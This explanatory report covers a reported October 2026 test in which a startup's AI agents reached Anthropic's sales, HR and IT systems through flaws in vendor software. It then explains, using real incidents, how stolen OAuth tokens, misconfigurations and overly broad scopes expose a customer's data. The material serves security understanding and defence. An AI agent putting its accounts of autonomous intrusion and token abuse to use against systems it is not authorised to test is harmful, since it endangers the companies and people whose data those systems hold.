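# How AI agents entered Anthropic's business systems through third-party software (October 2026)

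## What was reported in October 2026, by whom, and on what evidence?

In October 2026 the American cybersecurity startup Cathedral told Anthropic, which makes the Claude AI models, that Cathedral's own AI agents had found ways into Anthropic's internal business systems. The agents got in through flaws in software that Anthropic buys from other companies, and Cathedral said this took them less than 12 hours. The Washington Post reported the findings on 26 October after reviewing a draft of Cathedral's report. The technology site Gizmodo summarized the Post's article the same day. That summary, *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026), lists meeting transcripts, salaries and Slack messages among the material the agents could reach. Anthropic confirmed that the researchers had entered a "limited set" of its sales, human resources and IT systems, but said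 they had not reached users' conversations with Claude, source code or model weights (the trained numbers that make up an AI model).

An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools. Someone gives the model a goal, and it picks a step, such as sending a request to a web server, reads the result and then picks the next step itself. In an attack, the tools can be ordinary hacking software. *AI as Cyberattacker* (Schneier, 2025) quotes a passage by Anthropic about earlier attacks, which mentions password crackers and network scanners.

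Third-party software here means a product that a company buys or rents from another company, the vendor, for jobs such as payroll, sales records or IT support. The vendor usually runs the product and stores the customer's data on its own servers, so the customer depends on the vendor's security.

Cathedral ran its test under a bug bounty programme, a standing offer to pay outside researchers who find flaws and report them under published rules. Researchers get permission to attack within set limits, and the company hears about flaws before the public does. In its bounty policy, Anthropic asks researchers not to tell any third party that a flaw exists until they have its written confirmation. Anthropic also has a vulnerability disclosure programme. Such programmes set rules for reporting flaws, with or without payment, and Anthropic's excludes systems that its service providers run. Accounts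 differ on which programme applied to the test, which matters for the later dispute over whether it was within the rules.

### Cathedral

Reuters had reported Cathedral's launch on 22 July 2026, about three months before the story broke. Cathedral's four founders, Gavin Kliger, Luke Farritor, Marko Elez and Jack Stein, had all worked for the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the now defunct cost-cutting body that Elon Musk championed during the second Trump administration. Kliger had also been the Pentagon's chief data officer.

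Cathedral raised $160 million at a valuation of $1.4 billion. According to TNW's *Four former DOGE staffers raised $160 million at a $1.4 billion valuation*, the venture capital firms Andreessen Horowitz and Sequoia Capital led the round and each took a board seat. The seats are held by Marc Andreessen and Shaun Maguire, both allies of President Trump. Cathedral planned to sell the US government offensive and defensive AI-driven cyber operations against adversaries including China. In July it had disclosed no revenue or contracts, and TNW interpreted the valuation as a bet on the founders' government connections because the company had no product record.

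Cathedral apparently had customers by late October. 凤凰网's (ifeng's) *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), in Chinese, is the longest retelling of the Post's article. It cites a senior Trump administration official, who asked for anonymity, as saying that three federal agencies had recently signed cybersecurity contracts with Cathedral. The official also described the administration and the company working together to rehearse AI-related conflict scenarios. The retellings don't name the agencies or give the value of the contracts.

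### The sequence of events

The order of events is fairly clear, though almost none of them has a public date.

According to Anthropic, the only source for this claim, Cathedral first spent several days trying to break into Anthropic's own software and failed. Cathedral then turned to the vendors' products, and it says the agents found their paths through them in under 12 hours. The meaning of that figure depends on how the 12 hours relate to the days before them.

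Cathedral says it reported its findings through Anthropic's programme earlier in October and also notified the vendors, whose names it has withheld for security reasons. Anthropic says its monitoring had flagged some of the activity before Cathedral's report arrived. It switched off the affected products, turned them back on after the vendors confirmed fixes, and informed federal officials. The anonymous official says Cathedral's report circulated inside the government. A draft also reached the Post.

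Anthropic's statement doesn't make clear when it shut off the agents' access. *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026) quotes a spokesperson as saying that after the monitoring flagged activity "we shut off their access the same day". If that means the day of the alert, Anthropic's own defences ended the intrusion. But it could also mean the day of Cathedral's report, in which case the access stayed open after the alert until Cathedral got in touch.

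Neither company has given a public date for the start of the direct attempts, the agents' run, the first alert, the report to Anthropic or the vendors' fixes. Anthropic must have received the report between 1 October and 26 October, when the Post published its article. It probably received the report at least a day or two before the article, because the vendors had confirmed their fixes and the products were running again by the time Anthropic made its statement.

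Two of the retellings give a day for the disclosure, and both are wrong. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic’s Business Systems in Under 12 Hours*, dates Cathedral's disclosure of the exercise to 26 October, the day the Post published. 凤凰网 opens by dating the disclosure to Anthropic to 29 October, its own publication date, but says further down the same page that Cathedral reported its findings earlier in the month. A timeline based on either date would imply that the press knew as soon as Anthropic did, or sooner.

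### From the draft to the headlines

Nearly all public information about the case comes from Cathedral's draft report, as described in one Post article. The Post's reporters read the draft, obtained a statement from Anthropic, and spoke to the anonymous official and to people familiar with Cathedral's plans. They also asked an outside expert, Alex Stamos, to read the draft. Stamos is chief information security officer of the AI coding startup Cognition and a former director of the Stanford Internet Observatory.

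Other outlets then retold the article. Gizmodo did so the same day, and Tech Report published Chowdhary's piece within hours. On 28 October, Futurism published Tangermann's piece, Europa Press published *Agentes de IA de una 'startup' acceden a Anthropic* (2026), and Abdullahi (2026) published *AI Agents Breached Anthropic's Business Systems in 12 Hours, Report Says*. The Chinese version appeared on the 29th. About fifteen minutes later, the financial portal 金融界 republished it word for word as *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), crediting the original.

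Articles that repeat the Post's article do not independently confirm it, even though a reader who searches for the story will find what looks like broad agreement across three languages. A second report adds support when it could have come out differently. If another newsroom had seen Anthropic's access logs or questioned one of the vendors, it might have discovered that Cathedral was wrong, so its agreement would have been evidence. A journalist working from the Post's article writes much the same story whether or not Cathedral's draft is accurate, so the retelling doesn't make the draft more likely to be accurate. It also repeats any mistake in the original.

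The dependence is not always visible. Chowdhary never mentions the Post and attributes the facts directly to Cathedral's draft and to an Anthropic representative. But the representative's words are almost identical to those Tangermann credits to the Post. Anthropic may have sent the same statement to more than one newsroom, but it would still be one statement from one party. Yildirim asked Anthropic for comment and got no immediate reply, and Cathedral's spokesperson declined to comment.

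Reports also drop attributions as they repeat a story. The claim of three federal contracts comes from the anonymous official in the Chinese account, but Tangermann states "at least three federal agencies" as fact. AiSeek's *Internal system access path found in under 12 hours* (2026), an automated summary with a single source, is a worse case. It reports Anthropic as confirming that Cathedral's researchers used an AI agent to find a way in within 12 hours. Anthropic confirmed access to parts of three kinds of system, but the 12-hour figure is Cathedral's, and none of the fuller accounts reports that Anthropic endorsed it.

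Matthews (2026) reported in the Newsweek article *Security flaws in Anthropic tech 'exposed by ethical hackers'* on 25 November that another firm, Alt Security, had found dozens of flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol. Anthropic introduced the protocol, an open standard for connecting AI assistants to other computer systems, in 2024. Alt Security's researchers did not report a breach of Anthropic's own systems, though the headline could suggest one, so their work neither confirms nor corrects Cathedral's.

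The source of each statement therefore matters more than the number of articles repeating it. The best-supported fact is that Cathedral got into Anthropic's business systems, because Anthropic admits it and had good reason to deny it if it could. How long the agents took is known only from Cathedral. Anthropic is the only source for the failed direct attempts and for the assurance that the weights and customers' conversations stayed out of reach, though Cathedral does not dispute that assurance in the retellings.

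Stamos is the only named outsider in the chain, and he concluded that the researchers had found significant problems. His opinion is more useful than another retelling because he has the expertise to notice if a technical account is inconsistent. But he reviewed Cathedral's report, and while an expert can judge from such a document whether the described route is plausible and serious, checking that events happened as described would require the logs or the vendors' records. Other outsiders cannot easily check this either, because the vendors' names have been withheld. Withholding them is reasonable, since naming a product can point attackers at customers who have not yet secured it.

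### What each party stood to gain

Cathedral sells cybersecurity, so alarming findings about a famous company help advertise its product. In its draft, it calls the weaknesses in ordinary business software "a wake-up call for every company in America", and those companies are also its potential customers. People familiar with the matter gave the Post a more public-spirited motive, saying that Cathedral went after Anthropic to draw attention to the security problems of leading American AI developers. Cathedral could have had both motives, and neither shows whether its findings are right.

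Kliger, one of the founders, had a history with Anthropic before the test. Earlier in 2026, Anthropic refused to let the military use its technology for autonomous weapons or mass domestic surveillance, and the Pentagon responded by barring the company from federal systems. Kliger was reportedly involved in that dispute on the Pentagon's side. He also had a long-standing professional interest in the question being tested. While at the Pentagon, he took part in official exercises on what would follow if a foreign power obtained the research of Silicon Valley's frontier AI labs, according to people familiar with the matter.

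The anonymous official is not neutral either, because he or she works for an administration that had clashed with Anthropic and was hiring Cathedral. The official's most quoted remark, that China may soon do what "a bunch of kids" with a brand-new startup had done, supports the case for buying what Cathedral sells. Washington was also already worried about spying on AI companies when the official made the remark. Earlier in October, the FBI had arrested an OpenAI employee accused of planting a recording device in a conference room.

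Anthropic had at least as much at stake. On 26 October, the day the Post's article appeared, it filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) to register shares for sale to the public. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, reported that the filing lists the Pentagon among the risks to the business. The shares were trading by 19 November, and Matthews puts the company's value at its debut at about $2 trillion. Because Anthropic was about to ask investors for money, it had a reason to describe the intrusion as limited and to say, as it did, that Cathedral had exaggerated the national security implications and had not disclosed everything it did inside Anthropic's systems. But the share sale also made an outright lie risky, because Cathedral had its own record of the test and could have contradicted a false denial during the offering.

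These interests affect some statements more than others. Cathedral had a motive to exaggerate the importance of what it found, but inventing the access would have been foolish because Anthropic could check its own systems. Anthropic had a motive to play down the event but confirmed that it happened. The facts on which both accounts agree therefore deserve a good deal of trust, but the way either side characterizes them deserves much less.

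Stamos's position is the hardest to explain by self-interest. Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026) reports that in June he organised an open letter, signed by nearly 150 security leaders, urging the Trump administration to reverse its restrictions on access to two of Anthropic's models. Even so, he told the Post that Anthropic could have managed its software vendors better, though he allowed that connecting outside applications to company systems is an enormous problem for everyone.

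## What did the agents reach, and which products let them in?

Cathedral and Anthropic both say the agents got into Anthropic's business systems. Cathedral's draft report lists the kinds of data they reached, while Anthropic names the kinds of system, along with two kinds of record, and lists what Cathedral did not reach. Each column in the table is a separate list, so the entries in a row are unrelated.

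| What Cathedral says it reached | What Anthropic confirms | What Anthropic says Cathedral did not reach |
|---|---|---|
| Meeting transcripts | Access to a "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems | Users' messages to Claude and Claude's replies |
| Details of salaries and job offers | Some business contact details of customers and partners | Source code |
| Messages on Slack, a workplace messaging service, some of them about advanced AI models | Some basic user account records | Model weights |

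The first two columns only partly overlap. Salaries and job offers are normally kept in HR systems, so Anthropic's confirmation fits that part of Cathedral's list. But in the retellings, Anthropic neither confirms nor denies that the agents reached meeting transcripts or Slack messages. Those items are the most likely to reveal something about the company's research, and Cathedral is the only source for the claim that the agents reached them. Anthropic's silence is slight evidence for that claim, because the company could easily have denied the Slack access, if it hadn't happened, when it denied that the agents had reached the weights and accused Cathedral of exaggerating.

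"Basic user account records" could mean records of the accounts that Anthropic's staff use to sign in to office software, which one would expect to find in an IT system. It could also mean records of Claude users' accounts, in which case the agents could reach some customers' account details, though not their conversations. Yildirim and 凤凰网's Chinese account both mention the records alongside customers' and partners' contact details, which slightly favours the second reading, but neither explains the phrase.

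The word "limited" is just as vague. In Yildirim's version, Anthropic refers to a limited set of systems, which suggests a few out of many. The Chinese account refers to limited parts of those systems, and Europa Press refers to a limited set of internal information. Anthropic could truthfully use the word whether the agents had read ten files or every file in one system out of a hundred. The retellings give no number of files, messages or people.

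Anthropic's assurance about the third column also has limits, and the two accounts of it differ. Yildirim writes "source code", which would cover every program Anthropic has written, whereas the Chinese account refers only to the code of its AI systems. The difference may only be one of translation. Either version is compatible with Cathedral's claim about Slack. Employees can discuss an unreleased model at length without attaching its weights, so the messages may have held information about research even if everything in the third column stayed safe.

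Anthropic says that Cathedral did not reach these things, which does not mean that it could not have. The weights may have separate defences and no connection to the sales and HR tools. But the agents may also have stopped because Anthropic cut off their access, or because Cathedral had told them to stop.

### Finding a path, opening data and copying it

Suppose an agent discovers that a flaw in a sales tool would let it sign in as an administrator. It has found a path to whatever the administrator can see. If it then requests a salary file and the server sends one, it has opened data. If Cathedral still has the file after the test, it has copied data. Opening a file on a remote system already puts its text on the reader's computer, so whether the data counts as copied depends on whether the reader keeps it.

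The retellings don't clearly separate these steps. Yildirim writes that the agents took less than 12 hours "to find paths to sensitive information", while Tangermann writes that they accessed the transcripts, salaries and messages within that time. Europa Press lists the information the agents were able to access but doesn't say how much of it they opened. The safest reading is that the 12-hour figure refers to finding the paths, because the Chinese account also uses it for that step before describing the data.

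Anthropic says it has closed the paths, which is good evidence that the agents found them. The best evidence that the agents also opened data is Cathedral's own defence against Anthropic's complaints. Cathedral says it kept data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research. If its agents had opened nothing, it would presumably have said so. The description of the Slack messages also suggests that data was opened, because someone must have read at least a few of the messages, or the names of their channels, to know that they were about advanced models.

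Researchers have a reason to open some of the records they find. Access that looks possible may be blocked at the last step, and a company that pays for reports wants proof. One salary record proves access about as well as a thousand, so a careful tester opens very few. Cathedral says it worked in roughly this way, but only the access logs would show whether it did.

The retellings don't mention Cathedral keeping copies of Anthropic's data or denying that it did. An absolute minimum can still be more than zero, and a firm needs evidence to write up a test, so Cathedral may well have saved screenshots or extracts. Text could also remain in logs, since operators commonly record what their agents read. An agent must pass a document's contents to a language model to act on it, so if Cathedral rented the model from another company, the text would have passed through that company's servers as well.

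Anthropic told the Post, as quoted by Tangermann, that it has "no evidence that anyone exploited these vulnerabilities outside of Cathedral". This is some evidence that nobody else did, because the company was by then looking for signs of it. But Anthropic says in the same statement that its monitoring flagged "some" of Cathedral's activity, so the monitoring apparently missed some too, at least at first. A stealthier intruder might have left less evidence. The statement also covers only Anthropic, so the vendors' other customers would have to check their own records.

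### The software behind the intrusion

Nobody has publicly named the products, the vendors or the flaws. Chowdhary noted this on the day the story broke, and a news search on 6 December 2026 found no later article that names them.

The only public information about the products is what companies use them for. Europa Press and the Chinese account both describe business software for administrative and sales tasks, and the Chinese account adds that other companies use it too. Chowdhary lists tools for administration, sales, HR and IT. HR and IT may well come from Anthropic's statement, where they describe the systems the researchers entered. The longer list may still be right, since "administrative" could cover payroll or IT support. But the flawed software and the systems it exposed need not be the same. A flaw in a sales tool can expose HR records if the two are connected, and a reader of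 the longer list might then wrongly blame an HR product.

The number of products is uncertain. Tangermann writes of "a business software", Chowdhary refers to vendors in the plural, and the Chinese nouns could be singular or plural. Anthropic's spokesperson referred to "these vulnerabilities", so there was more than one flaw, but they could all have been in one product.

Cathedral says it told the vendors about the flaws. The Chinese account reports this and adds, in the same sentence, that the vendors' identities were not made public for security reasons. This seems to mean that Cathedral withheld the names, but Chinese often leaves out the subject of a clause, so the writer may have meant that the Post withheld them.

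If Cathedral took the product names out before it circulated the draft, perhaps only Cathedral, Anthropic and the vendors can identify the products. If the draft contains the names and the Post left them out, the Post's reporters, Stamos and the officials who read the draft know them too, and a leak is more likely.

Anthropic knows which products it switched off, but the retellings don't quote it naming them or explaining why it hasn't. Its contracts may require confidentiality. It also turned the products back on after the repairs, so it would have little reason to tell attackers which software it still depends on.

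The security argument for withholding the product names was stronger before the vendors fixed the flaws. If a vendor runs the product on its own servers, one fix protects every customer, and naming the product afterwards does much less harm. If customers run their own copies, each must install an update, and publishing the name could still endanger those who have not. Anthropic waited for the vendors to confirm fixes, and its account does not mention installing anything, which fits the first case slightly better. However, the retellings are too brief for this to be strong evidence.

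Alt Security, the firm that found flaws in software built around the Model Context Protocol, faced a similar choice. According to Matthews, it had publicly identified five vulnerabilities that had fixes available and privately reported dozens more, many of which were still unfixed. If Cathedral does the same, it could name at least some of the products once it is confident that customers are safe.

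A vendor may already have described one of the flaws where a news search would miss it, such as in a security notice on its own site or a numbered entry in the Common Vulnerabilities and Exposures (CVE) catalogue. Security teams use this public list to check which updates they need. An entry would not have to mention Anthropic or Cathedral. There may also be no entry, because vendors that repair a flaw on their own servers often publish nothing when customers have nothing to install.

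Anthropic's Form S-1, its share prospectus, is a poor guide to which products let the agents in. A prospectus warns investors about what could reduce the value of their shares, and for that purpose the cost of an intrusion matters much more than which tool allowed it. The prospectus might omit a product that let the agents in, or name a supplier only because the business depends on it.

### Guessing the product from the data

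The kinds of data on Cathedral's list may indicate which products let the agents in. Slack is the obvious candidate because Cathedral says its agents reached Slack messages, and because Anthropic's use of Slack had already drawn criticism. In September, according to the Chinese account, an Anthropic employee resigned publicly and attacked the company for, among other things, relying on conventional commercial software. The employee wrote on X that technology of this kind should not be launched from a private company's Slack workspace.

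An attacker can read a company's Slack messages without exploiting a flaw in Slack. Companies connect other products to Slack, for example so that a sales tool can post news of a deal in a channel, and some of these integrations can also read what people write there. An attacker who takes over one of those integrations can read the same messages. Messages can also leave Slack when an employee pastes one into a support ticket or a search tool stores a copy.

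The little evidence there is suggests a connected product. "Administrative and sales software" would be an odd description of a messaging service. Europa Press reports that Stamos, who read the draft, talked about the risk of connecting third-party applications to company systems. He may have been speaking generally, but it would be a natural comment on a draft that described an intrusion through such a connection. Anthropic also switched off the affected software until the vendors had fixed it. Switching off a messaging service that staff use all day would have disrupted the company, and the retellings mention no disruption. A short interruption might not have been reported, though, so this doesn't rule out Slack.

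Meeting transcripts are also a weak clue to which product let the agents in. A video-call service or note-taking tool may produce a transcript, but people then save it in a shared folder, post it in a channel or attach it to a record in a customer database, which may be a different product. The flawed software was for administration and sales, so the customer database is at least as plausible a route as the transcription tool.

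Job offers pass through even more products. A recruiter may draft one in a hiring system, send it through an electronic signature service and copy the salary into a budget. Each of these products would hold the salary, and a flaw in any of them could expose it.

One could also start from a list of Anthropic's suppliers, since companies that process data for their customers often publish the names of the other firms that handle it for them. Such a list would supply candidates but wouldn't show which of them had a flaw. If the agents had entered through only one of ten administrative and sales products on the list, and nothing else distinguished the products, a guess would be wrong nine times out of ten. The right product might not even be on the list, because these lists usually concern customers' data, and a tool that holds only Anthropic's own staff records wouldn't need to be listed.

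The date of a security update is also weak evidence of a vendor's involvement. A vendor that released one in October 2026 might have been responding to Cathedral, but large software companies release such updates all the time. Matthews's article mentions Amazon Web Services because Alt Security's researchers bypassed security checks in software the company had developed. They did so in controlled experiments, which the article does not connect with Cathedral. None of the retellings mentions the Model Context Protocol as part of the agents' route.

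More detail about the Slack messages would help narrow down which product let the agents in, because an integration can usually read only the channels its permissions cover. If the agents could read only a few of the sales team's channels, they probably got in through a connected sales tool. If they could read private messages across the whole company, the flaw was more likely in Slack itself or in a product with administrator access to it. The access logs could show which application was used, because software that reads Slack on someone's behalf must present an access token (a digital credential that replaces a password), and Slack issues each token to a particular application.

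## How can a flaw in a vendor's product expose its customer's data?

Neither Cathedral nor Anthropic has published how the agents got from the vendors' software to Anthropic's data. Other companies have described similar intrusions in much more detail, and their accounts show the main ways this can happen. Most of these ways depend on how a company connects the products it buys.

### How a company connects a product

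Suppose a company buys a sales tool that runs on the vendor's servers. The tool reads the company's customer records and its salespeople's calendars, then suggests whom to call next.

With single sign-on, the tool sends the salespeople to their company's identity provider, such as Google or Microsoft, to sign in. The provider checks their password and usually a second factor, such as a code on a phone, then sends the tool a signed confirmation of who they are. The salespeople don't need a separate password for the tool, and the vendor never handles the one they use. When someone leaves, the company can close one account to stop that person from signing in to any of the connected tools. But single sign-on doesn't protect records if a flaw lets a stranger request them without signing in.

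The tool also needs data from the customer database and the calendar, and someone at the company has to approve that access. A consent screen lists the permissions the tool requests, and an administrator can approve them for the whole company. Some companies also let ordinary employees approve a tool for their own accounts, and then the administrator may never hear of it.

After the approval, the system that holds the data issues an access token to the tool, usually through a standard called OAuth. The token has a scope, which might let the tool read calendars but not change them or open email. Agarwal (2026), in *What the Vercel / Context.ai Incident Means for You*, explains that Google also issues a refresh token and that the vendor keeps both on its servers. The tool uses the refresh token to get a new access token when the old one expires, so it can keep working without anyone signing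 in again. A thief who copies the tokens from the vendor may not have to sign in either, because the employee has already passed the second-factor check and the system doesn't repeat it for each request.

Many integrations act through a service account, which belongs to a program instead of a person, so the connection keeps working after the employee who set it up leaves. But a strange sign-in may go unnoticed, because no employee uses the account from day to day. Administrators may also give the account broad permissions, because it has to work for every user of the tool.

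Finally, the tool may copy the company's data to the vendor's servers, where it can remain after the connection is cut. During a security incident in 2025, Salesforce, whose customer database many companies use, disconnected software made by the sales software company Salesloft. Salesloft told customers on its *Trust Center*, where it posts security notices, that the software would keep using the data it had last copied. Revoking a token therefore stops a product from reading new data but doesn't remove what the vendor already has. The vendor may also pass the data to its own suppliers, known as subprocessors.

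### Four kinds of failure

An attacker can reach the customer's data through a flaw in the vendor's code, a token stolen from the vendor or a mistake in the customer's own settings. If the scope is wider than the task needs, the attacker can reach more. The table shows who can deal with each problem.

| Failure | Who can detect it | Who can fix it | What limits the damage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaw in the vendor's code | The vendor, outside researchers, or a customer who notices odd activity | The vendor, though customers who run their own copies must install the update | Keeping little sensitive data in the product |
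| Token stolen from the vendor | The vendor can detect the theft; the customer and the system that issued the token can detect its use | Any of them can usually cut off the token, but only the vendor can secure its own servers | Narrow scopes, and tokens that work only from the vendor's known internet addresses |
| Customer's misconfiguration | The customer, or outsiders who test its public pages | The customer | Denying access by default |
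| Scope wider than the task needs | The customer, before any attack takes place | The customer, or the vendor by requesting less | Requiring an administrator to approve each connection |

The Anthropic case looks most like a flaw in the vendors' code. 凤凰网 reports that Anthropic waited for the vendors' fixes, which suggests that the vendors had to change something themselves, because a company can correct its own settings without their help. Even with such a flaw, the amount of data at risk would have depended partly on what Anthropic stored in the products and which permissions it had granted them.

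A customer may be the first to notice a sign of a flaw in a vendor's code, as happened with Metabase, which makes software for analysing company data. Al-Sakran (2026), in *August 2026 Security Vulnerability*, reports that a customer of its hosted service noticed on 3 August that someone had created a digital key outside working hours. Metabase then found that the same internet address had created keys on two customers' systems through the same sequence of steps, a pattern only the vendor could see. It blocked the attack for all its hosted customers at once. According to Plushcap's summary of Metabase's account, also titled *August 2026 Security Vulnerability*, the attacker compromised under 3% of hosted customers.

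Metabase couldn't do the same for companies that ran their own copies, such as the cloud hosting company Scalingo. Metabase published a warning on 6 August, but Scalingo's security team didn't learn of the problem until the 10th, according to the company's *SSB-2026-004* (2026). Scalingo took its copy offline, installed the fix, began replacing credentials and notified the French data protection authority. The breach affected about 90,000 people. Scalingo found no evidence that the attacker had reached the applications and databases it runs for customers.

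A flaw in ServiceNow's software, which handles IT support and other office tasks, resembles the Anthropic case in another way. In June 2026, it let people who had not signed in query some customers' data. ServiceNow had received a confidential report of a similar problem through its bug bounty programme on 22 April, according to iThome's *ServiceNow公布安全事件初步調查，稱資料查詢活動可能來自研究人員*. Someone began successfully querying customers' systems on 2 June, and several customers forwarded reports of the problem over the next two days. TechRadar's *ServiceNow reveals security issue affecting customer data* dates the fix to 5 June, more than six weeks after the April report. The fix restricted the affected part of the software to signed-in users.

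ServiceNow concluded that the queries probably came from security researchers or from customers doing their own research. Researchers told it that they had neither kept nor used any data. Even if that is true, a customer still has to find out which of its records strangers saw. Several security firms made this point at the time and warned companies not to treat the incident as minor just because researchers were probably responsible. A customer also can't tell from a successful query whether the sender meant well.

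In a misconfiguration, the vendor's code works as designed, but the customer's settings open the data to the wrong people. Salesforce's *Protecting Your Data* (2026) describes attacks that exploited such settings in Experience Cloud, which companies use to build public websites on top of their Salesforce records. Visitors who haven't signed in share one "guest" profile, and each company decides what guests may see. Some companies had let guests see far more than they intended, so strangers could request customer records without a password. The attackers searched for these websites with an altered version of a tool for finding this mistake. The *Cybersecurity Alert* from FINRA, the body that oversees US brokerage firms, names the attackers as the extortion group ShinyHunters and says the group was using the stolen data to deceive firms' staff and clients, for instance by telephone.

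Salesforce says that its platform has no flaw and blames its customers' settings. It has a commercial reason to say so, but independent researchers agree. *DIVD-2026-00005* (Plasmeijer, 2026), written for the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, also treats the problem as misconfiguration. The remedy is for each customer to correct its own permissions.

The vendor still affects how easily customers make such mistakes. Salesforce's advice has nine steps, one of which requires customers to check individual data fields by hand because no automatic check exists. Salesforce also warns that some personal details may not be protected by default for companies that joined before spring 2022. A busy administrator could easily miss one of these points. The safest approach, which Salesforce recommends, is to start with no guest access and restore only what tests show the website needs.

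Unlike a misconfiguration of this kind, an overly wide scope doesn't let strangers in on its own. A calendar tool that also has permission to read email may cause no harm for years, but anyone who compromises the tool can read the email too.

### The theft of Salesloft Drift tokens

Salesloft's Drift is a chatbot that companies put on their websites to talk to potential customers. Many companies had connected it to their Salesforce databases, so Drift held tokens for those databases. In August 2025, an attacker used the tokens to copy data from companies around the world.

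The break-in had begun months earlier, on 22 March, according to Mandiant, a Google-owned incident-response firm that Salesloft hired. As Salesloft describes the findings, the attacker had access between March and June to the company's account on GitHub, a service for storing source code. The attacker copied code, added a guest user and collected secrets such as passwords and keys, then got into the part of Amazon's cloud where Drift ran and took the customers' tokens. In September, CyberScoop noted that Salesloft had not explained how the attacker got into the GitHub account. Salesloft later wrote in a summary that the attacker had used GitHub access tokens, but didn't explain where those came from.

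Google's threat intelligence group reported in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* (Larsen, Lin and colleagues, 2025) that the thefts ran from 8 August to at least 18 August. It found no flaw in Salesforce itself, which had accepted valid tokens. The group told The Hacker News (2025) that it knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations. The number of victims may be lower, since the attacker may not have used every token.

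One victim, the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare, published an unusually detailed account. According to Cloudflare (2025), the attacker first entered its Salesforce database late on 12 August and listed the kinds of record it held. Over the next two days they studied the support cases, which contain customers' requests for help, and counted accounts, contacts and users. They also looked up how many requests Salesforce would accept, apparently to avoid drawing attention. Nearly two days later they returned to count the cases. On 17 August they signed in from a new address, copied the text of the cases in just over three minutes and deleted the export job, but Cloudflare was able to reconstruct the theft from the remaining logs.

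The attacker prepared for more than four days, so Cloudflare had a much better chance of noticing the preparation than of interrupting the three-minute export. It apparently did neither, because it says its response began when Salesforce and Salesloft contacted it on 23 August. An alert for sign-ins from unfamiliar places might have helped. Cloudflare now recommends such alerts, although it says companies often struggle to obtain logs of traffic between two outside services.

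The stolen cases contained customers' contact details and everything they had typed, but no attachments. Some customers had pasted in credentials while asking for help, although Cloudflare doesn't ask for them. Cloudflare searched the text and found 104 tokens for its own services. It replaced them all and saw no sign that anyone had misused them.

The attacker probably wanted credentials of this kind most. Larsen and colleagues observed the attacker searching stolen data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and tokens for the data storage service Snowflake. Losing a support ticket can therefore be more dangerous than losing a list of customers, even if the company considers both ordinary business records. Help Net Security's *Cloudflare confirms data breach linked to Salesloft Drift supply chain compromise* lists four other victims, Zscaler, Palo Alto Networks, SpyCloud and Tanium, all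 cybersecurity companies whose own expertise did not make up for the vendor's failure.

On 20 August, Salesloft and Salesforce revoked all of Drift's active tokens for Salesforce. This protected every affected customer at once, including those who didn't yet know about the theft. But Salesloft's notice that day gave them little reason to investigate. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reported that Salesloft asked customers to reconnect Drift to Salesforce without mentioning the token theft. Cloudflare didn't learn that it was affected until three days later, almost a week after the attacker took the support cases.

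Salesloft had indicated early on that companies were safe if they hadn't connected Drift to Salesforce, but this was also wrong. On 28 August, two days after first publishing their report, Larsen and colleagues added that the attacker had also taken tokens for Drift's email product. The attacker had used these on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google then advised all Drift customers to treat every token stored in or connected to Drift as potentially compromised.

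Cloudflare removed all of Salesloft's software and disconnected every outside product from its Salesforce database. It reconnected them one at a time with new credentials, which it now replaces every week. On 2 September it informed the affected customers. Cloudflare accepted part of the blame, writing, "We are responsible for the choice of tools we use". Salesloft took Drift offline on 5 September, brought it back on the 16th, and then gradually restored its connections to other products.

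Customers could have limited the damage by restricting where the tokens worked. Salesloft said that genuine Drift traffic should come only from a known set of internet addresses, and it listed the two addresses in Cloudflare's account as malicious. If a company had set Salesforce to accept Drift's token only from Drift's own addresses, Salesforce would have refused sign-ins from those two addresses. The attacker had already entered Drift's servers and might have got around this by working from them, but they would have had to stay there, where Salesloft might have noticed them.

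The security company Sophos had a simpler protection because, according to Sophos (2025), it used Drift but had never connected the product directly to Salesforce. Its subsidiary Secureworks had stopped using Drift and all its integrations in April 2025, four months before the thefts from Salesforce. Sophos still replaced its credentials and asked its own suppliers whether the incident had affected them.

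The same kind of theft happened again in June 2026 through Klue, whose software gives sales teams information about competitors. ThaiCERT's *Salesforce Disables Klue Integration After OAuth Token Theft Affects Some Customer Data* describes how attackers entered Klue's systems on 11 June with an old test credential that Klue no longer used but had never switched off. The attackers added code that collected customers' tokens, and Salesforce disabled the integration on 17 June. Klue's customers could not have cancelled the test credential and probably had no way of knowing it existed.

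### A scope that was too wide

On 19 April 2026, Vercel, which hosts websites and applications for software developers, disclosed an intrusion that had started with an AI office tool from the startup Context.ai. Vercel had never bought the tool, but at least one of its employees had signed up for it. The tool could carry out tasks in users' other applications, and the employee connected it to a work account on Google Workspace, which provides email, documents and calendars. According to Context.ai's *Security Update* (2026), the employee chose "Allow All" on the consent screen, and Vercel's settings apparently let one person grant such broad access.

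An attacker later broke into Context.ai's servers and appears to have taken the employee's token. According to Vercel (2026), the attacker took over the employee's Google account, used it to get into their Vercel account, and then moved on to Vercel's internal systems. There the attacker read some customers' environment variables, the settings an application loads when it runs, which often include passwords and keys. Wiz's *Context.ai OAuth Token Compromise* calls this a "double supply chain attack" because the attacker went through Context.ai to reach Vercel and then through Vercel to reach its customers.

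The attacker still had to steal the token, as in the Drift case, but its broad permissions made the theft much more damaging. If the token had only allowed the tool to create presentations, it would have been far less useful for taking over the account. Context.ai could have requested less access, the employee could have refused to grant it, and Vercel could have required an administrator's approval. Vercel attributes the incident to the compromise of Context.ai, while Context.ai points to the employee's choice and Vercel's settings. These accounts are compatible, and either company could have prevented the intrusion.

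Detecting the attack was harder. Context.ai noticed the break-in at its servers in March, hired investigators and informed one customer, but didn't realise the attacker had probably taken users' tokens until Vercel supplied information in April. Vercel would have seen an approved tool using permissions an employee had granted. Trend Micro, a security company, makes the same point about attacks that use legitimate permissions. It estimates that the attack took only about two months, from a malware infection at the vendor to the theft of the environment variables.

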